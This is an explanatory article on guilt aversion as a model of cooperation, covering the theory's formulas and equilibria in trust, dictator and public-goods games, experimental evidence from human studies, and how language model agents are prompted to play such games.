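# Guilt aversion as a model of cooperation in language model agents

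## What is guilt aversion, and in which games is it studied?

Guilt aversion is a theory from behavioural economics about why people cooperate when selfishness would pay better. Suppose two partners have €2 in a joint project. One of them, the trustor, can either dissolve the project, so that each gets €1, or leave the money in. If she leaves it in, the pot doubles to €4, and her partner, the trustee, decides alone whether to take all of it or split it equally. She cannot punish him if he takes everything. But he believes that she expects half, and he dislikes the thought of leaving her €2 short of that, so he splits the pot.

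Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure of Belief-Dependent Preferences in a Trust Game*, had 320 economics students in Milan play this game for real money. The trustee in the example is motivated by guilt aversion, a preference for not giving others less than they expected to receive. If he believed that she expected nothing, guilt aversion would give him no reason to share instead of taking the €4. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, made the amount of guilt depend on how far what the other person gets falls short of what the player believes that person expected. Economists had already used similar ideas in models of corruption and marriage. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, then developed a version for games in general.

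The idea comes from psychology. In 1994 Roy Baumeister, Arlene Stillwell and Todd Heatherton named "the infliction of harm, loss, or distress on a relationship partner" as the typical cause of guilt. They added that people who feel guilty about failing a partner's expectations change their behaviour in ways that tend to preserve the relationship. Economists use a narrower version of the idea. Baumeister and his colleagues found guilt strongest in close relationships, where people expect mutual concern, while a laboratory game usually pairs anonymous strangers who meet once. Battigalli (2025) also points out in *Trust and Guilt Aversion* that psychologists mostly study what people do after they feel guilty, such as making repairs. Economists study how people act to avoid the feeling, as when a trustee splits the pot because they would feel guilty otherwise.

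### Payoffs, beliefs and equilibrium

A player's material payoff is the money or points they receive, not counting any feelings or values. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, illustrate the difference with a traveller who tips a taxi driver exactly what she thinks he expects. If she has $50 and tips $5, her material payoff is $45 and the driver's is $5. If she believes he expected $8, her utility, the economist's measure of how much she wants an outcome, is lower than her material payoff because she feels guilty about the missing $3.

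A first-order belief is what a player thinks another player will do. In the joint project, the trustor might think there is a 60% chance that the trustee will split the pot. Since a split gives her €2, she expects €1.20 on average. A second-order belief is what a player thinks another player expects of them. For example, the trustee might think that she puts the chance of a split at 60%. Guilt aversion depends on this second-order belief because the trustee cannot directly observe what she expects. A guilt-averse trustee who wrongly believes that she expects €2 may share even if she expects nothing.

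Experimenters have to ask participants for these beliefs. Attanasi and colleagues asked each trustor to guess what percentage of the trustees in her session would share, and asked each trustee to guess his partner's answer. Participants could earn €5 for a correct guess. Charness and Dufwenberg instead asked trustees to guess the average guess of the trustors who had chosen to trust.

Economists call a game psychological when players' utility depends on beliefs as well as on material payoffs. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti set out the framework in 1989. In an ordinary game, a trustee choosing between two final divisions of the money needs to know only the divisions. In a psychological game, his best choice can also depend on what he thinks the trustor expected, so it can change even when the divisions stay the same.

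An equilibrium is a set of choices and beliefs in which every player does what is best for them given their beliefs, and every belief is correct. If both partners care only about money, the trustor expects the trustee to take the pot, so she dissolves the project, and he would indeed have taken it. If he is sufficiently guilt averse, there is also an equilibrium in which she expects a split and leaves the money in, he knows that she expects it, and he splits. The gloomy equilibrium can survive alongside this one, since a trustee who thinks she expects nothing from him has nobody to disappoint. (One may doubt how plausible it is. A trustor who leaves her money in has presumably done so because she expects something back.)

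Charness and Dufwenberg's main hypothesis is that a trustee should be more likely to cooperate the more he thinks the trustor expects. They note that it concerns only the individual trustee, so the usual test of guilt aversion does not require players to have reached an equilibrium, which strangers who play once have had no chance to learn.

### The three games

In the standard **trust game**, the trustor starts with a sum such as $10 and decides how much to send to the trustee. The experimenter multiplies whatever she sends, usually by three, and the trustee decides how much to return. If she sends all $10, he holds $30 and could return $15, leaving her $5 better off. A purely selfish trustee returns nothing, so a selfish trustor who foresees this sends nothing, and the two forgo the $20 they could have gained.

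Many guilt experiments use a shorter version with only two options for each player. In Charness and Dufwenberg's design, the trustor can stay out, which gives both players $5. If she goes in, the trustee can keep $14 and leave her with nothing, or he can accept $10 and roll a die that gives her $12 five times out of six and nothing otherwise, for an average of $10. Selfish players end with $5 each, although each would get $10 on average if she went in and he rolled. Because of the die, a trustor who gets nothing cannot tell whether he kept the $14 or the roll was unlucky, so a trustee who cooperates is not simply avoiding being found out.

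The theory applies mainly to the trustee. A trustor may take the risk of sending money because she hopes to profit, so the amount she sends is poor evidence about guilt. She could in principle feel guilty about holding back from a trustee who was counting on her, but most analyses, including that of Attanasi and colleagues, assume that she cares only about her own money.

The **dictator game** involves no trust. One player, the dictator, receives a sum and decides how much to give to a recipient, who makes no choice. A purely selfish dictator would give nothing, but people give about 28% on average, according to an earlier meta-study cited by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. Economists commonly read such giving as altruism, but guilt aversion could also explain it. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007) note in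 *Testing Guilt Aversion* that a guilt-averse dictator's generosity depends on how much the dictator believes the recipient expects to receive. The taxi tip is a dictator game in which custom sets that expectation. In a laboratory, the recipient is a stranger who may not expect much, so the dictator has to guess what the recipient expects.

In a **public-goods game**, each member of a group decides how much of their endowment to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all members. Suppose four people have $100 each and the multiplier is two. Each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the contributor, so a purely selfish player contributes nothing. But if all four contribute everything, each ends up with $200, compared with $100 if nobody contributes.

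Battigalli and Dufwenberg name contributions to public goods as a natural application of their theory. A player in a public goods game can let down several people, and their model adds up the player's guilt toward each of them. In a four-person group, a member who believes that the other three expect a contribution of $50, and who contributes nothing, leaves each of them $25 short. The second-order belief is also harder to determine than in a two-player game, because the other three may expect different amounts.

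### Guilt aversion beside other motives

Generosity is common in these games, but it is hard to interpret because several motives can produce it. Altruism is a concern for how much the other person gets. Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal payoffs, regardless of what anyone expected. Reciprocity is the wish to return kindness with kindness, and unkindness with unkindness. Experiments can distinguish guilt aversion from these motives by changing only the trustor's expectation while keeping her action and the amounts of money fixed.

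| Motive | What it responds to | The trustee's giving as the trustor's expectation rises |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt aversion | How far the trustor ends up short of what she expected | Rises |
| Reciprocity | How kind the trustor's action was | Falls |
| Altruism | How much the trustor gets | Stays flat |
| Inequity aversion | The gap between the two payoffs | Stays flat |

The entry for reciprocity reflects the fact that the more the trustor expects back, the less kindness the trustee has to repay. If she leaves her money in while expecting nothing back, she is giving him a present, but if she is sure of getting half back, she is making an investment. For the €2 project, Attanasi and colleagues measure her kindness as the amount she expects the trustee to receive, minus the average of that amount and the €1 he would have received had she dissolved the project. If she expects him to take everything,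 she expects him to get €4, so the average is €2.50 and her kindness is €1.50. If she is certain of a split, she expects him to get €2, so the average is €1.50 and her kindness is €0.50.

Experimenters can use this difference to tell the motives apart. Attanasi and colleagues asked trustees to imagine that they had taken the whole €4, then state how much they would pay back if the trustor had put the chance of sharing at 0%, 10%, and so on up to 100%. Repayments that rise with this percentage point to guilt aversion, and repayments that fall point to reciprocity. Someone with both motives may pay back most at the two ends, producing a U shape, so one person's answers may not fit a single line of the table.

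Giving may also stop rising once the expectation becomes unreasonable. Battigalli and Dufwenberg remark that if a driver expected the traveller's entire wallet, she might find him obnoxious and enjoy giving him nothing. The simple version of guilt aversion sets no limit on the expectations that can cause guilt, but Battigalli offers a variant in which expectations above some legitimate level, such as an equal share, cause no additional guilt.

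The word "guilt" also appears in a model that does not include expectations. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for inequity aversion with two parameters, α for the dislike of having less than the other player and β for the dislike of having more. Economists often call β the guilt parameter. In the joint project, a trustee who takes the pot is €4 ahead, so taking is worth 4 − 4β to him, while an equal split is worth 2. He splits if β is above one half, whether the trustor expected €2 or nothing. An estimate of β for a language model therefore measures its aversion to being ahead and does not show whether its choices respond to what others expect.

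### How a language model plays

A language model agent is a large language model that receives a situation in text and whose output a program carries out as a choice. In the trust game in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026), a system message announces a standard trust-game experiment. The user's message gives the model a number of dollars, which exist only in the prompt, and states by how much the amount it sends will grow. It then explains that the other participant may return some of the money and asks for a single whole number, which a second model extracts from the reply. There are reasons to try a theory of human motives on such a player even if it feels nothing. It learned from human writing, in which people constantly describe what they owe each other, so its choices may follow the same patterns. Researchers also hope to use models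 as stand-ins for human participants, a possibility that *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) explores with the model whose trustworthiness looks most human.

Researchers set up these games in different ways. The trust-game prompt in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) includes a personal profile and has separate templates for trustor and trustee. The public-goods prompt in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) can include a personality for the model and the likelihood that other players have certain personalities. It also includes instructions to treat the choice as a real economic decision and never refer to it as a game. Zhang and colleagues take the ten most probable next tokens (the fragments of text from which a model builds its answer), keep those that are valid amounts, and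 average them weighted by probability, rather than relying on a single reply.

A test of guilt aversion requires the second-order belief of a trustee, dictator or contributor, meaning that player's belief about what the other player expects. Two recent papers deal with first-order beliefs. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) elicits choices in both roles of a trust game, together with beliefs about the other participant's behaviour. A prompt in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) asks the model, as trustor, to explain its decision in light of its expectations about the other player. To test guilt aversion, the experimenter has to ask for the second-order belief separately or state in the prompt what the other player expects. Without it, a generous transfer is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues observe that a model may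 give generously because it has learned a general pattern for social decisions, or because it reacts to cues in that one setting.

Wording is one such cue. Dong and colleagues wrote 40 versions of each game with the same choices and payoffs. In one, the trust game became a decision about funding a joint marketing campaign with a business partner. They tested five models, all of them older or small, and found that a pattern fitted to a model's choices under some wordings often predicted its choices under another wording poorly. They treat this as a failure because nothing relevant to the payoffs had changed. But a business partner who has just proposed a campaign plausibly expects more than an anonymous participant does, and a guilt-averse person would respond to that difference. The prompts neither state an expectation nor ask the model for one, so the shifts could reflect sensitivity either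 to what a partner expects or merely to the wording.

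## How does the theory turn the fear of disappointing someone into a prediction?

To tell whether a player is responding to a partner's expectations or only to the wording of a game, a researcher needs to know how much a given expectation should change the player's choice. Economists took eighteen years to get from the first mathematics of belief-dependent motives to a general formula for guilt in games.

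### From surprise to guilt

*Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1989) begins with a woman who can send a man either flowers or chocolates. He likes both, but she enjoys surprising him, so she sends whichever she thinks he doesn't expect. Sending one gift for certain can't be an equilibrium, because in equilibrium he would correctly expect that gift, and she would then prefer to send the other. The only equilibrium has her send each gift half the time. In an ordinary game where only one person moves, that person always has a best option and can take it. Payoffs that depend only on the gift therefore can't reproduce her behaviour. To describe it, an economist has to make her utility depend on his expectation.

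Martin Dufwenberg first applied this kind of mathematics to relationships in a 1995 dissertation chapter, "Time-Consistent Wedlock with Endogenous Trust". Dufwenberg (2002), in *Marital investments, time consistency and emotions*, treats marriage as a trust game in which one spouse invests and the other may let them down. In his model, the second mover's utility depends directly on what they believe the first mover expects.

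That worked for one particular game, but in a general theory of guilt, a player's utility must depend on what other people believe, and sometimes on what they come to believe after the game. The 1989 framework allowed utility to depend only on the player's own beliefs before play starts. Battigalli and Dufwenberg removed both limits in a 2005 working paper, published in 2009 as *Dynamic psychological games*. Their 2007 paper on guilt builds on the working paper.

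### Simple guilt, step by step

This example again uses Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game, with the die roll replaced by its average result. If the trustor stays out, both players get $5. If she goes in, the trustee can either share, which gives them $10 each, or keep, which gives him $14 and her nothing. In this case, she goes in and thinks there is an 80% chance that he will share.

The calculation of simple guilt starts with what she expected to receive before play began, which is 80% of $10, or $8. This is a prediction, whether or not she also thinks she deserves the money. Her shortfall is then what she expected minus what she got, or zero if she got at least that much. If he keeps the $14, she is $8 short.

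The next step is to find the part of her shortfall that is due to his choice, which is her shortfall minus the smallest one he could have left her with. If he had shared, she would have had no shortfall, so he is responsible for the full $8. Multiplying this amount by his guilt sensitivity, θ, gives the amount to subtract from his material payoff. With a θ of 0.6, guilt lowers the value of keeping the money by $4.80, to $9.20. Sharing is worth $10 to him, so the theory predicts that he will share.

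As a formula, with player i as the one who may feel guilty and player j as the one who may be disappointed, simple guilt is:

utility of i = material payoff of i − θ × (shortfall of j − smallest shortfall of j that i could have brought about)

where the shortfall of j is the larger of zero and j's expected payoff minus j's actual payoff.

When a player can let down several people, Battigalli and Dufwenberg give the player's guilt toward each person its own θ, so the same player can be very sensitive to guilt toward a friend and indifferent to letting down a stranger.

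Subtracting the unavoidable part matters when luck is involved. In the version with the die, a trustee may roll a one, which leaves the trustor with nothing. She gets $8 less than she expected, but she would have received nothing no matter what he did, so he has no reason to feel guilty. Battigalli and Dufwenberg show that a player would make the same choices without this subtraction, since the unavoidable part is the same for all of the player's options. They keep it because nobody can be guilty of what other people did.

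Since the trustee has only his second-order belief to go on, he chooses whatever gives him the highest utility on average given what he thinks she expects. The formula is therefore a description of how he chooses, and he need not experience the number it produces. (This also means that a programmer could subtract the same number from the reward of a learning agent that feels nothing.)

### Guilt from blame

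Some people may care less about letting someone down than about what that person will think of them. Guilt from blame is Battigalli and Dufwenberg's model of this second motive. Before the game, player i has a plan and some idea of what player j expects, so i can work out how far the plan is likely to let j down. After the game, j looks at whatever she can observe, often just her own payoff, and tries to infer how large a let-down i had intended. The inferred amount is the blame, and i loses θ for each unit of it:

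utility of i = material payoff of i − θ × (the let-down that j, at the end, infers i intended)

This requires beliefs up to the fourth order. What i intended depends on i's second-order belief, j's inference about that intention is a third-order belief, and i has to form a fourth-order belief about that inference.

The paper illustrates the difference with a theft. Cleo has $2, and Ann and Bob decide separately and at the same time whether to steal it. If only one of them steals, that person gets the $2, and if both steal, they get $1 each. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a θ of 1.5 toward Cleo, and everyone expects both to abstain. Under simple guilt, Ann has no reason to steal, because she would gain $2 but feel guilt equivalent to losing 1.5 × $2 = $3.

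Under guilt from blame, Ann has to consider what Cleo would conclude from seeing only that her money was gone. Cleo would think one theft vastly more likely than two, so her suspicions of Ann and Bob would add up to 100%, and at least one of them would attract no more than half. If she would suspect them equally, Ann can expect to be blamed for only $1. Her guilt would then be equivalent to losing $1.50, which is less than the $2 she would gain, so she steals. If Cleo would suspect one of them more, the other has even more reason to steal. The honest outcome is an equilibrium under simple guilt whenever θ is above 1, but it can be one under guilt from blame only if θ is at least 2.

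The die in Charness and Dufwenberg's game can also hide the trustee's choice. If the trustor is certain that the trustee will roll and she then receives nothing, she will attribute it to bad luck. A trustee who cares only about blame can therefore keep the $14 however high his θ is. Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out in their 2020 survey that he can no longer escape blame this way if the trustor learns afterwards what he chose. Under simple guilt, what she learns afterwards makes no difference to him, so an experimenter could separate the two motives by changing only what the trustor finds out at the end.

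The two versions have the same equilibria in games where two players move at the same time and chance plays no part, at least when players do not randomise. Simple guilt is easier to calculate because it needs only second-order beliefs.

### Three thresholds

A player with simple guilt compares what they gain by falling short of an expectation with what the people who held it lose. The player meets the expectation if their guilt sensitivity, θ, is at least the gain divided by the loss.

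In the trust game above, let τ be the probability that the trustee thinks the trustor assigns to his sharing. He thinks she expects 10τ dollars, so keeping the money is worth 14 − 10θτ to him, and sharing is worth 10. He therefore shares if θ is at least 0.4/τ. This threshold is 0.4 if he thinks she is certain he will share, 0.8 if he thinks she puts the chance at 50%, and 4 if he thinks she puts it at 10%.

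A trustee with a guilt sensitivity (θ) of 0.5 shares if he thinks the trustor puts the chance of sharing (τ) at 80% or more, and one with a θ below 0.4 never shares. These figures depend on the payoffs. In the joint project worth €4, taking everything gains the trustee €2 and costs the trustor €2, so the threshold for θ is 1/τ. Someone who shares in the first game may therefore take everything in the second, even if his sensitivity to guilt hasn't changed.

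Even when the trustee rolls the die, the trustor receives nothing one time in six. The 2007 formula takes this into account, which raises the threshold slightly, to 0.48/τ. Charness and Dufwenberg use a simpler calculation that leaves it at 0.4/τ.

In a dictator game, each dollar the dictator holds back from what the recipient expects gains him one dollar and costs her one dollar, so the threshold is 1. Suppose he has $10 and thinks she expects $3. If his θ is 1.5, giving $3 is worth $7 to him, giving $2 is worth $6.50, and giving nothing is worth $5.50, so he gives $3. If his θ is 0.5, giving $3 is still worth $7, but giving nothing is worth $8.50, so he gives nothing. He never gives more than $3, because a fourth dollar would cost him a dollar without reducing his guilt.

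So a dictator with simple guilt either gives exactly what he thinks the recipient expects or gives nothing. Jensen and Kozlovskaya (2016), in *A Representation Theorem for Guilt Aversion*, trace this to the formula for simple guilt, which assumes that a person would give up the same amount of money to reduce their guilt by one unit however rich they are. They call this amount the price of a clear conscience and argue that a richer person would plausibly pay more. They propose replacing the material payoff in the formula with its logarithm.

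The change makes partial giving possible. With $10 and a θ of 0.2 (the two versions measure θ on different scales), a dictator meets any expectation up to $5. If he thinks the recipient expects $8, he still gives $5. Raising the expectation above $5 therefore doesn't increase the gift, even without the assumption that the dictator considers such an expectation illegitimate. This is closer to how people behave in experiments, where large gifts are rare.

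In a public-goods game, a player's guilt toward each of the other members adds up. Suppose four people have $100 each, and each dollar in the pool returns 40 cents to every member. Someone who holds back a dollar is 60 cents better off, and the other three lose 40 cents each, or $1.20 together. If all three expected her to contribute that dollar, her guilt is equivalent to losing $1.20 × θ, which is more than the 60 cents she gains if θ exceeds 0.5. Contributing more than they expect would lose her 60 cents per extra dollar without reducing her guilt. She therefore contributes exactly what they expect if θ is above 0.5, and nothing if it is lower.

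In Jensen and Kozlovskaya's two-player case, the threshold is (1 − a)/a if each dollar returns a dollars to each player. With n players, the same reasoning gives (1 − a)/((n − 1)a). In a group of eleven with the same return of 40 cents, a θ of only 0.15 would be enough for full compliance. It seems doubtful that guilt grows in proportion to the number of people one lets down by a few cents each. If it grows more slowly, the threshold in large groups is higher than the formula implies.

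The calculation also assumes that the other members expect the same contribution. If they instead expect $20, $50 and $80, a player with a θ of 1 contributes $50. Each dollar up to $50 costs her 60 cents and spares at least two people a loss of 40 cents, which is worth at least 80 cents to her. Each dollar beyond $50 would still cost her 60 cents but spare only one person that loss, which is worth 40 cents to her. The other assumption is that everyone else contributes as expected. Guilt depends on what people end up with, so if one member contributes more than expected, another can contribute less without leaving anyone with less than they expected.

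### Why defection can survive any amount of guilt

The thresholds describe what one player does given an expectation. In an equilibrium the expectation must also be correct, but many different expectations can meet that condition. If a dictator's θ is above 1, he gives whatever the recipient expects, whether that is nothing, $3 or all $10. Every amount from $0 to $10 is therefore an equilibrium, unlike in the example of the woman who enjoys surprising people, where no single gift is.

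Jensen and Kozlovskaya consider this a serious flaw, because a theory that allows every possible donation cannot be wrong about any of them. The objection is sound if the aim is to predict donations from θ alone. It has less force against Charness and Dufwenberg's hypothesis about how giving changes with second-order beliefs, because that hypothesis could easily turn out to be false. Still, a researcher who has not measured or controlled second-order beliefs can fit guilt aversion to almost any pattern of giving.

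Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove two general results about these equilibria. The first, Observation 2, applies to games in which everyone moves at the same time and chance plays no part. If nobody randomises and a set of choices is an equilibrium when players care only about material payoffs, it remains an equilibrium under either version of guilt, whatever each player's θ.

Guilt-averse players may still both defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. They get $7 each if both cooperate and $4 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $12 and the other player gets nothing. When both expect defection, each expects $4 and receives it, so neither has let the other down. A player who switched to cooperation would lose $4 without avoiding any guilt. The same reasoning applies to any outcome in which no player could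 earn more by deviating alone. Players who correctly predict that outcome get what they expect, so a player who deviated would avoid no guilt and might disappoint someone.

Mutual defection is therefore stable even between two extremely guilt-prone people if each expects the other to defect. Likewise, a group whose members all expect zero contributions can contribute nothing indefinitely. Ann and Bob can both steal from Cleo without feeling guilty if she expects them to.

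Both conditions in Observation 2 are necessary. For an example involving chance, suppose Ann chooses between giving Bob a safe $5 and giving him a gamble that pays $12 or nothing with equal probability. Ann gets nothing either way, so if she cares only about money, choosing the gamble is an equilibrium, in which Bob expects $6. The gamble leaves him $6 short of that half the time, or $3 on average, while the safe option leaves him only $1 short. If Ann is at all sensitive to guilt, she switches to the safe option, even though the gamble pays Bob more on average.

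The order of moves can matter too. In another example from the 2007 paper, with numbers filled in, Ann can stop at once, which gives her $1 and Bob $2, or continue. If she continues, Bob can stop, which gives her nothing and him $1, or continue. If he continues, Ann either takes $6 and leaves him nothing or splits the money so that each gets $3. If both care only about money, Ann would take the $6, so Bob would stop before she could, and Ann therefore stops at the start. But suppose her θ is above 1.5. Bob began the game expecting $2, so her guilt at leaving him nothing would outweigh the extra $3 she gets by taking everything, and she would rather split. Bob can foresee this and would continue, so Ann does better by continuing as well, and stopping at the start is no longer an equilibrium.

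The trust game also has an order of moves, but its no-trust equilibrium survives, because the trustor gives up her sure $5 herself when she goes in. Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni (2015), in *Incomplete Information Models of Guilt Aversion in the Trust Game*, show that this equilibrium exists whatever the players' θ. (In a footnote they extend Observation 2 to all games without chance moves, which cannot be right for simple guilt given the example of Ann and Bob.)

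Observation 3 is more encouraging. If every player's θ is high enough, any efficient outcome of a game without chance moves can be reached in an equilibrium of the game with simple guilt. An outcome is efficient here if every other outcome would leave at least one player with less money. Examples are sharing in the trust game, full contributions to the public good, and mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, the trustee needs a θ of 0.4 if the trustor is certain that the trustee will share. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players need a θ of about 0.71, because a defector gains $5 and leaves the other player with $7 less than expected.

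Together, the two results mean that guilt makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Of two pairs of players with the same θ and payoffs, one may cooperate fully and the other not at all, depending on what each pair has come to expect. Communication can move a pair from one equilibrium to the other, because a trustor who believes the trustee's promise to share will be disappointed if the trustee breaks it.

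Efficient outcomes can also be very unfair. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma expect Ann to cooperate and Bob to defect, so that Bob expects $12 and Ann expects nothing. If Ann defects instead, she gains $4 and leaves Bob $8 short of what he expected, so a θ of 0.5 is enough to keep her cooperating. Mutual cooperation requires a θ of 0.71, so at least with these payoffs, simple guilt supports one-sided exploitation more easily than mutual cooperation.

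Jensen and Kozlovskaya consider this a weakness of the formula, because most people who cooperate in such experiments expect the other player to cooperate too. Under their logarithmic version, Ann would never accept an outcome that left her with nothing.

### When players do not know each other's guilt sensitivity

The equilibria above assume that everyone knows everyone else's θ. Battigalli and Dufwenberg call this "clearly farfetched", and it cannot be true of strangers in a laboratory. Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni drop the assumption for the joint project, in which the trustor gives up a sure €1 for the chance of receiving €2. In their first model, only the trustee can feel guilt, and only he knows how much. Trustors disagree about how guilt-prone trustees are, and trustees disagree about what trustors think.

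A trustor who cares only about her own money will leave it in the project only if she thinks the chance of a split is at least 50%, since otherwise she would do better to take her €1. The trustee can therefore treat her trust as evidence that her expectations are high. Dufwenberg calls this reasoning psychological forward induction.

In the trust game with a sure $5, the same inference means that the trustee should put τ at one half or more. He will then share if his θ is above 0.8, even if he knows nothing else about the trustor. The inference is stronger when she gives up more to go in. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran sessions in which both players got $7 if the trustor stayed out. A selfish trustor would then go in only if she put the chance of sharing at 70% or more, so a θ above about 0.57 would guarantee sharing. A dictator can't make this inference, because the recipient makes no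 choice.

The model with private θ still has an equilibrium without trust, because a trustee who never expects to be trusted may interpret trust as a mistake. In every equilibrium where some trustors leave their money in, trustees with a θ below 1 take everything, whatever they believe, and those with a θ above 2 always share. Those in between share if they think the trustor is confident enough that the trustee will share. Trustors leave their money in if they think the chance of sharing is above one half, and otherwise dissolve the project.

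As a result, some trustors trust and others don't, some trustees share and others take, and many people hold intermediate beliefs. This looks much more like a real experiment than the equilibria with known θ, in which players who do not randomise are certain of what will happen. The model also implies Charness and Dufwenberg's hypothesis, as long as a trustee's θ is unrelated to his beliefs about what trustors think.

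In a second model, trustors can also feel guilt, which makes trust harder to interpret. A trustee who plans to take everything and is sure the trustor will leave her money in expects €4. If she dissolves the project, he gets €1, which is €3 less than he expected. If her θ is above one third, she would rather lose her own €1 than disappoint him. Attanasi and colleagues find an equilibrium in which every trustee takes the whole pot and guilt-prone trustors still leave their money in. These trustees correctly believe that trustors expect nothing back, so they feel no guilt about taking it.

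This may help to explain why, in Charness and Dufwenberg's sessions without messages, only 19 of 45 trustees thought that the trustors who trusted put the chance of sharing above 50%, the level a selfish trustor would need. With the $7 alternative, the required level was 70%, and only 15 of 48 trustees thought that trustors put the chance above it. Attanasi and colleagues suggest that trustees may have suspected trustors of acting out of guilt. Many trustees may also never have asked themselves why anyone would trust them. Either way, a trustee who thinks the trustor puts the chance of sharing at 30% shares only if his guilt sensitivity θ is at least 1.33, compared with 0.8 for one who infers from her trust that she puts it at 50%.

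## Do people give more when they believe more is expected of them?

In trust games, people usually give more when they believe more is expected of them. The evidence begins with *Measuring Beliefs in an Experimental Lost Wallet Game* (Dufwenberg and Gneezy, 2000), in which one player could either take a sum of less than 20 Dutch guilders or leave it. If she left it, a second player divided 20 guilders between the two of them as he liked. The first player is like someone who finds a wallet and can either keep the cash or hand it in and hope for a reward.

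Second players gave more when they thought first players expected more, as guilt aversion predicts. They did not give more when the first player had given up a larger sum. This conflicts with psychological forward induction, which implies that a guilt-averse second player will return more to someone who gave up 15 guilders than to someone who gave up 5. But many first players who gave up the money expected to get back less than they had given up, so a second player who assumed they expected at least that much would often have been wrong.

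### Messages and a hidden die roll

Charness and Dufwenberg ran their trust game with 230 pairs at the University of California, Santa Barbara, where participants earned an average of $16 for about an hour. Each trustee decided whether to roll the die or keep the $14 before learning whether his partner had gone in, so every trustee made a choice. In three of the five treatments, one of the two players could first write the other any message on a sheet of paper.

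The experimenters asked about beliefs only after collecting everyone's choices. Trustors guessed what share of trustees had rolled, and trustees guessed the average guess of the trustors who had gone in. Anyone within five percentage points of the correct figure earned $5. This order prevented the questions from influencing the choices, though participants' answers could still be influenced by what they had chosen.

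| If the trustor stays out, and who writes | Trustors who went in | Trustees who rolled | Average guess of trustees who rolled | Average guess of trustees who kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 each, nobody | 25 of 45 (56%) | 20 of 45 (44%) | 54% | 40% |
| $5 each, trustee | 31 of 42 (74%) | 28 of 42 (67%) | 73% | 45% |
| $5 each, trustor | 31 of 46 (67%) | 18 of 46 (39%) | 70% | 50% |
| $7 each, nobody | 11 of 48 (23%) | 12 of 48 (25%) | 67% | 37% |
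| $7 each, trustee | 23 of 49 (47%) | 24 of 49 (49%) | 69% | 42% |

(The published table of beliefs appears to have the trustees' guesses in the two $7 treatments the wrong way round. The order here is the one that agrees with the overall averages in the paper.)

In all five treatments, trustees who rolled had higher estimates of what trustors expected than trustees who kept the money. The gap ranged from 15 to 30 percentage points and was statistically significant in each treatment.

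Messages from trustees also made cooperation much more common. With $5 as the alternative, the share of pairs in which the trustor went in and the trustee rolled rose from 20% to 50%. With $7, it rose from 8% to 31%. Expectations rose too. In the $5 treatments, trustors' average guess rose from 41% to 59%, and trustees' guess about trustors rose from 46% to 64%.

Most of the effect came from promises, which Charness and Dufwenberg defined broadly as any statement of intent to roll. Of the 48 trustees who made one, 79% rolled, compared with 33% of the 43 who could have made one but didn't. One of the trustees who broke a promise wrote "Choose In and I will Roll You have my word", then kept the $14 when his partner went in.

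Guilt aversion can explain why promises work, since a promise raises what the trustor expects. Inequity aversion doesn't explain this, because a message doesn't change the payoffs. Reciprocity predicts the opposite effect. A dislike of breaking one's word could also explain why promises work, but not why trustees with higher second-order beliefs roll more often even when nobody can send a message.

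Trustors in this experiment never learned what their partners had chosen. Bracht and Regner (2011), in *Moral Emotions and Partnership*, used the same game but told some trustors afterwards whether the trustee had rolled. Trustees knew in advance whether their partner would find out, and those whose choice would be revealed cooperated about 10% more. Guilt from blame, unlike simple guilt, predicts this difference. But so does shame, which many psychologists associate with being seen to do wrong. The result therefore shows that some trustees care what the trustor will think of them, but not which emotion is responsible. Second-order beliefs and promises also predicted cooperation in their experiment.

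### Measuring guilt and disclosing it

The evidence for guilt aversion in these experiments is a pattern across many people. Attanasi and colleagues instead tried to measure each trustee's preferences directly and test whether they predicted that trustee's behaviour. Their 320 participants played the €2 joint project twice, each time with a different partner, and stated their beliefs before each choice.

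Between the two games, 120 trustees filled in the questionnaire, stating how much they would repay under each of eleven possible expectations. For 80 of them, the experimenters showed the answers to a trustor, who copied them out by hand. For the other 40, nobody else saw the answers. The remaining 40 trustees filled in the questionnaire only after the second game. Trustees in the disclosure group knew that a trustor would see their answers but learned only later that she would be their next partner, so they had no obvious reason to pose as generous. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of the other two groups.

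To turn the answers into a measure of preferences, Attanasi and colleagues used a formula with both guilt and reciprocity in it:

utility of trustee = ln(1 + his payoff) − (G/4) × (her disappointment)² + R × (her kindness) × (her payoff)

G is the trustee's sensitivity to guilt, and R is his sensitivity to reciprocity. Her disappointment is her shortfall, and her kindness is measured as described earlier. Squaring the disappointment makes one large let-down worse than two half its size. For each trustee, the researchers chose the values of G and R that best reproduced his eleven answers, then classified him by the shape of the resulting curve.

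| Repayments as the trustor's expectation rises | Interpretation | Trustees |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Guilt prevails | 88 (55%) |
| Fall, then rise | Guilt prevails only at high expectations | 8 (5%) |
| Fall | Reciprocity prevails | 26 (16%) |
| Stay at the same positive amount | Neither prevails; consistent with inequity aversion | 14 (9%) |
| Stay at zero | Selfish | 24 (15%) |

Guilt was thus the most common motive by a wide margin. The raw answers of 22 of the 160 trustees fitted none of the five shapes, so their classification is forced. Most of these trustees offered more as the expectation rose, then less as it rose further. Leaving them out hardly changes the result, as repayments rose with the expectation for 81 of the other 138.

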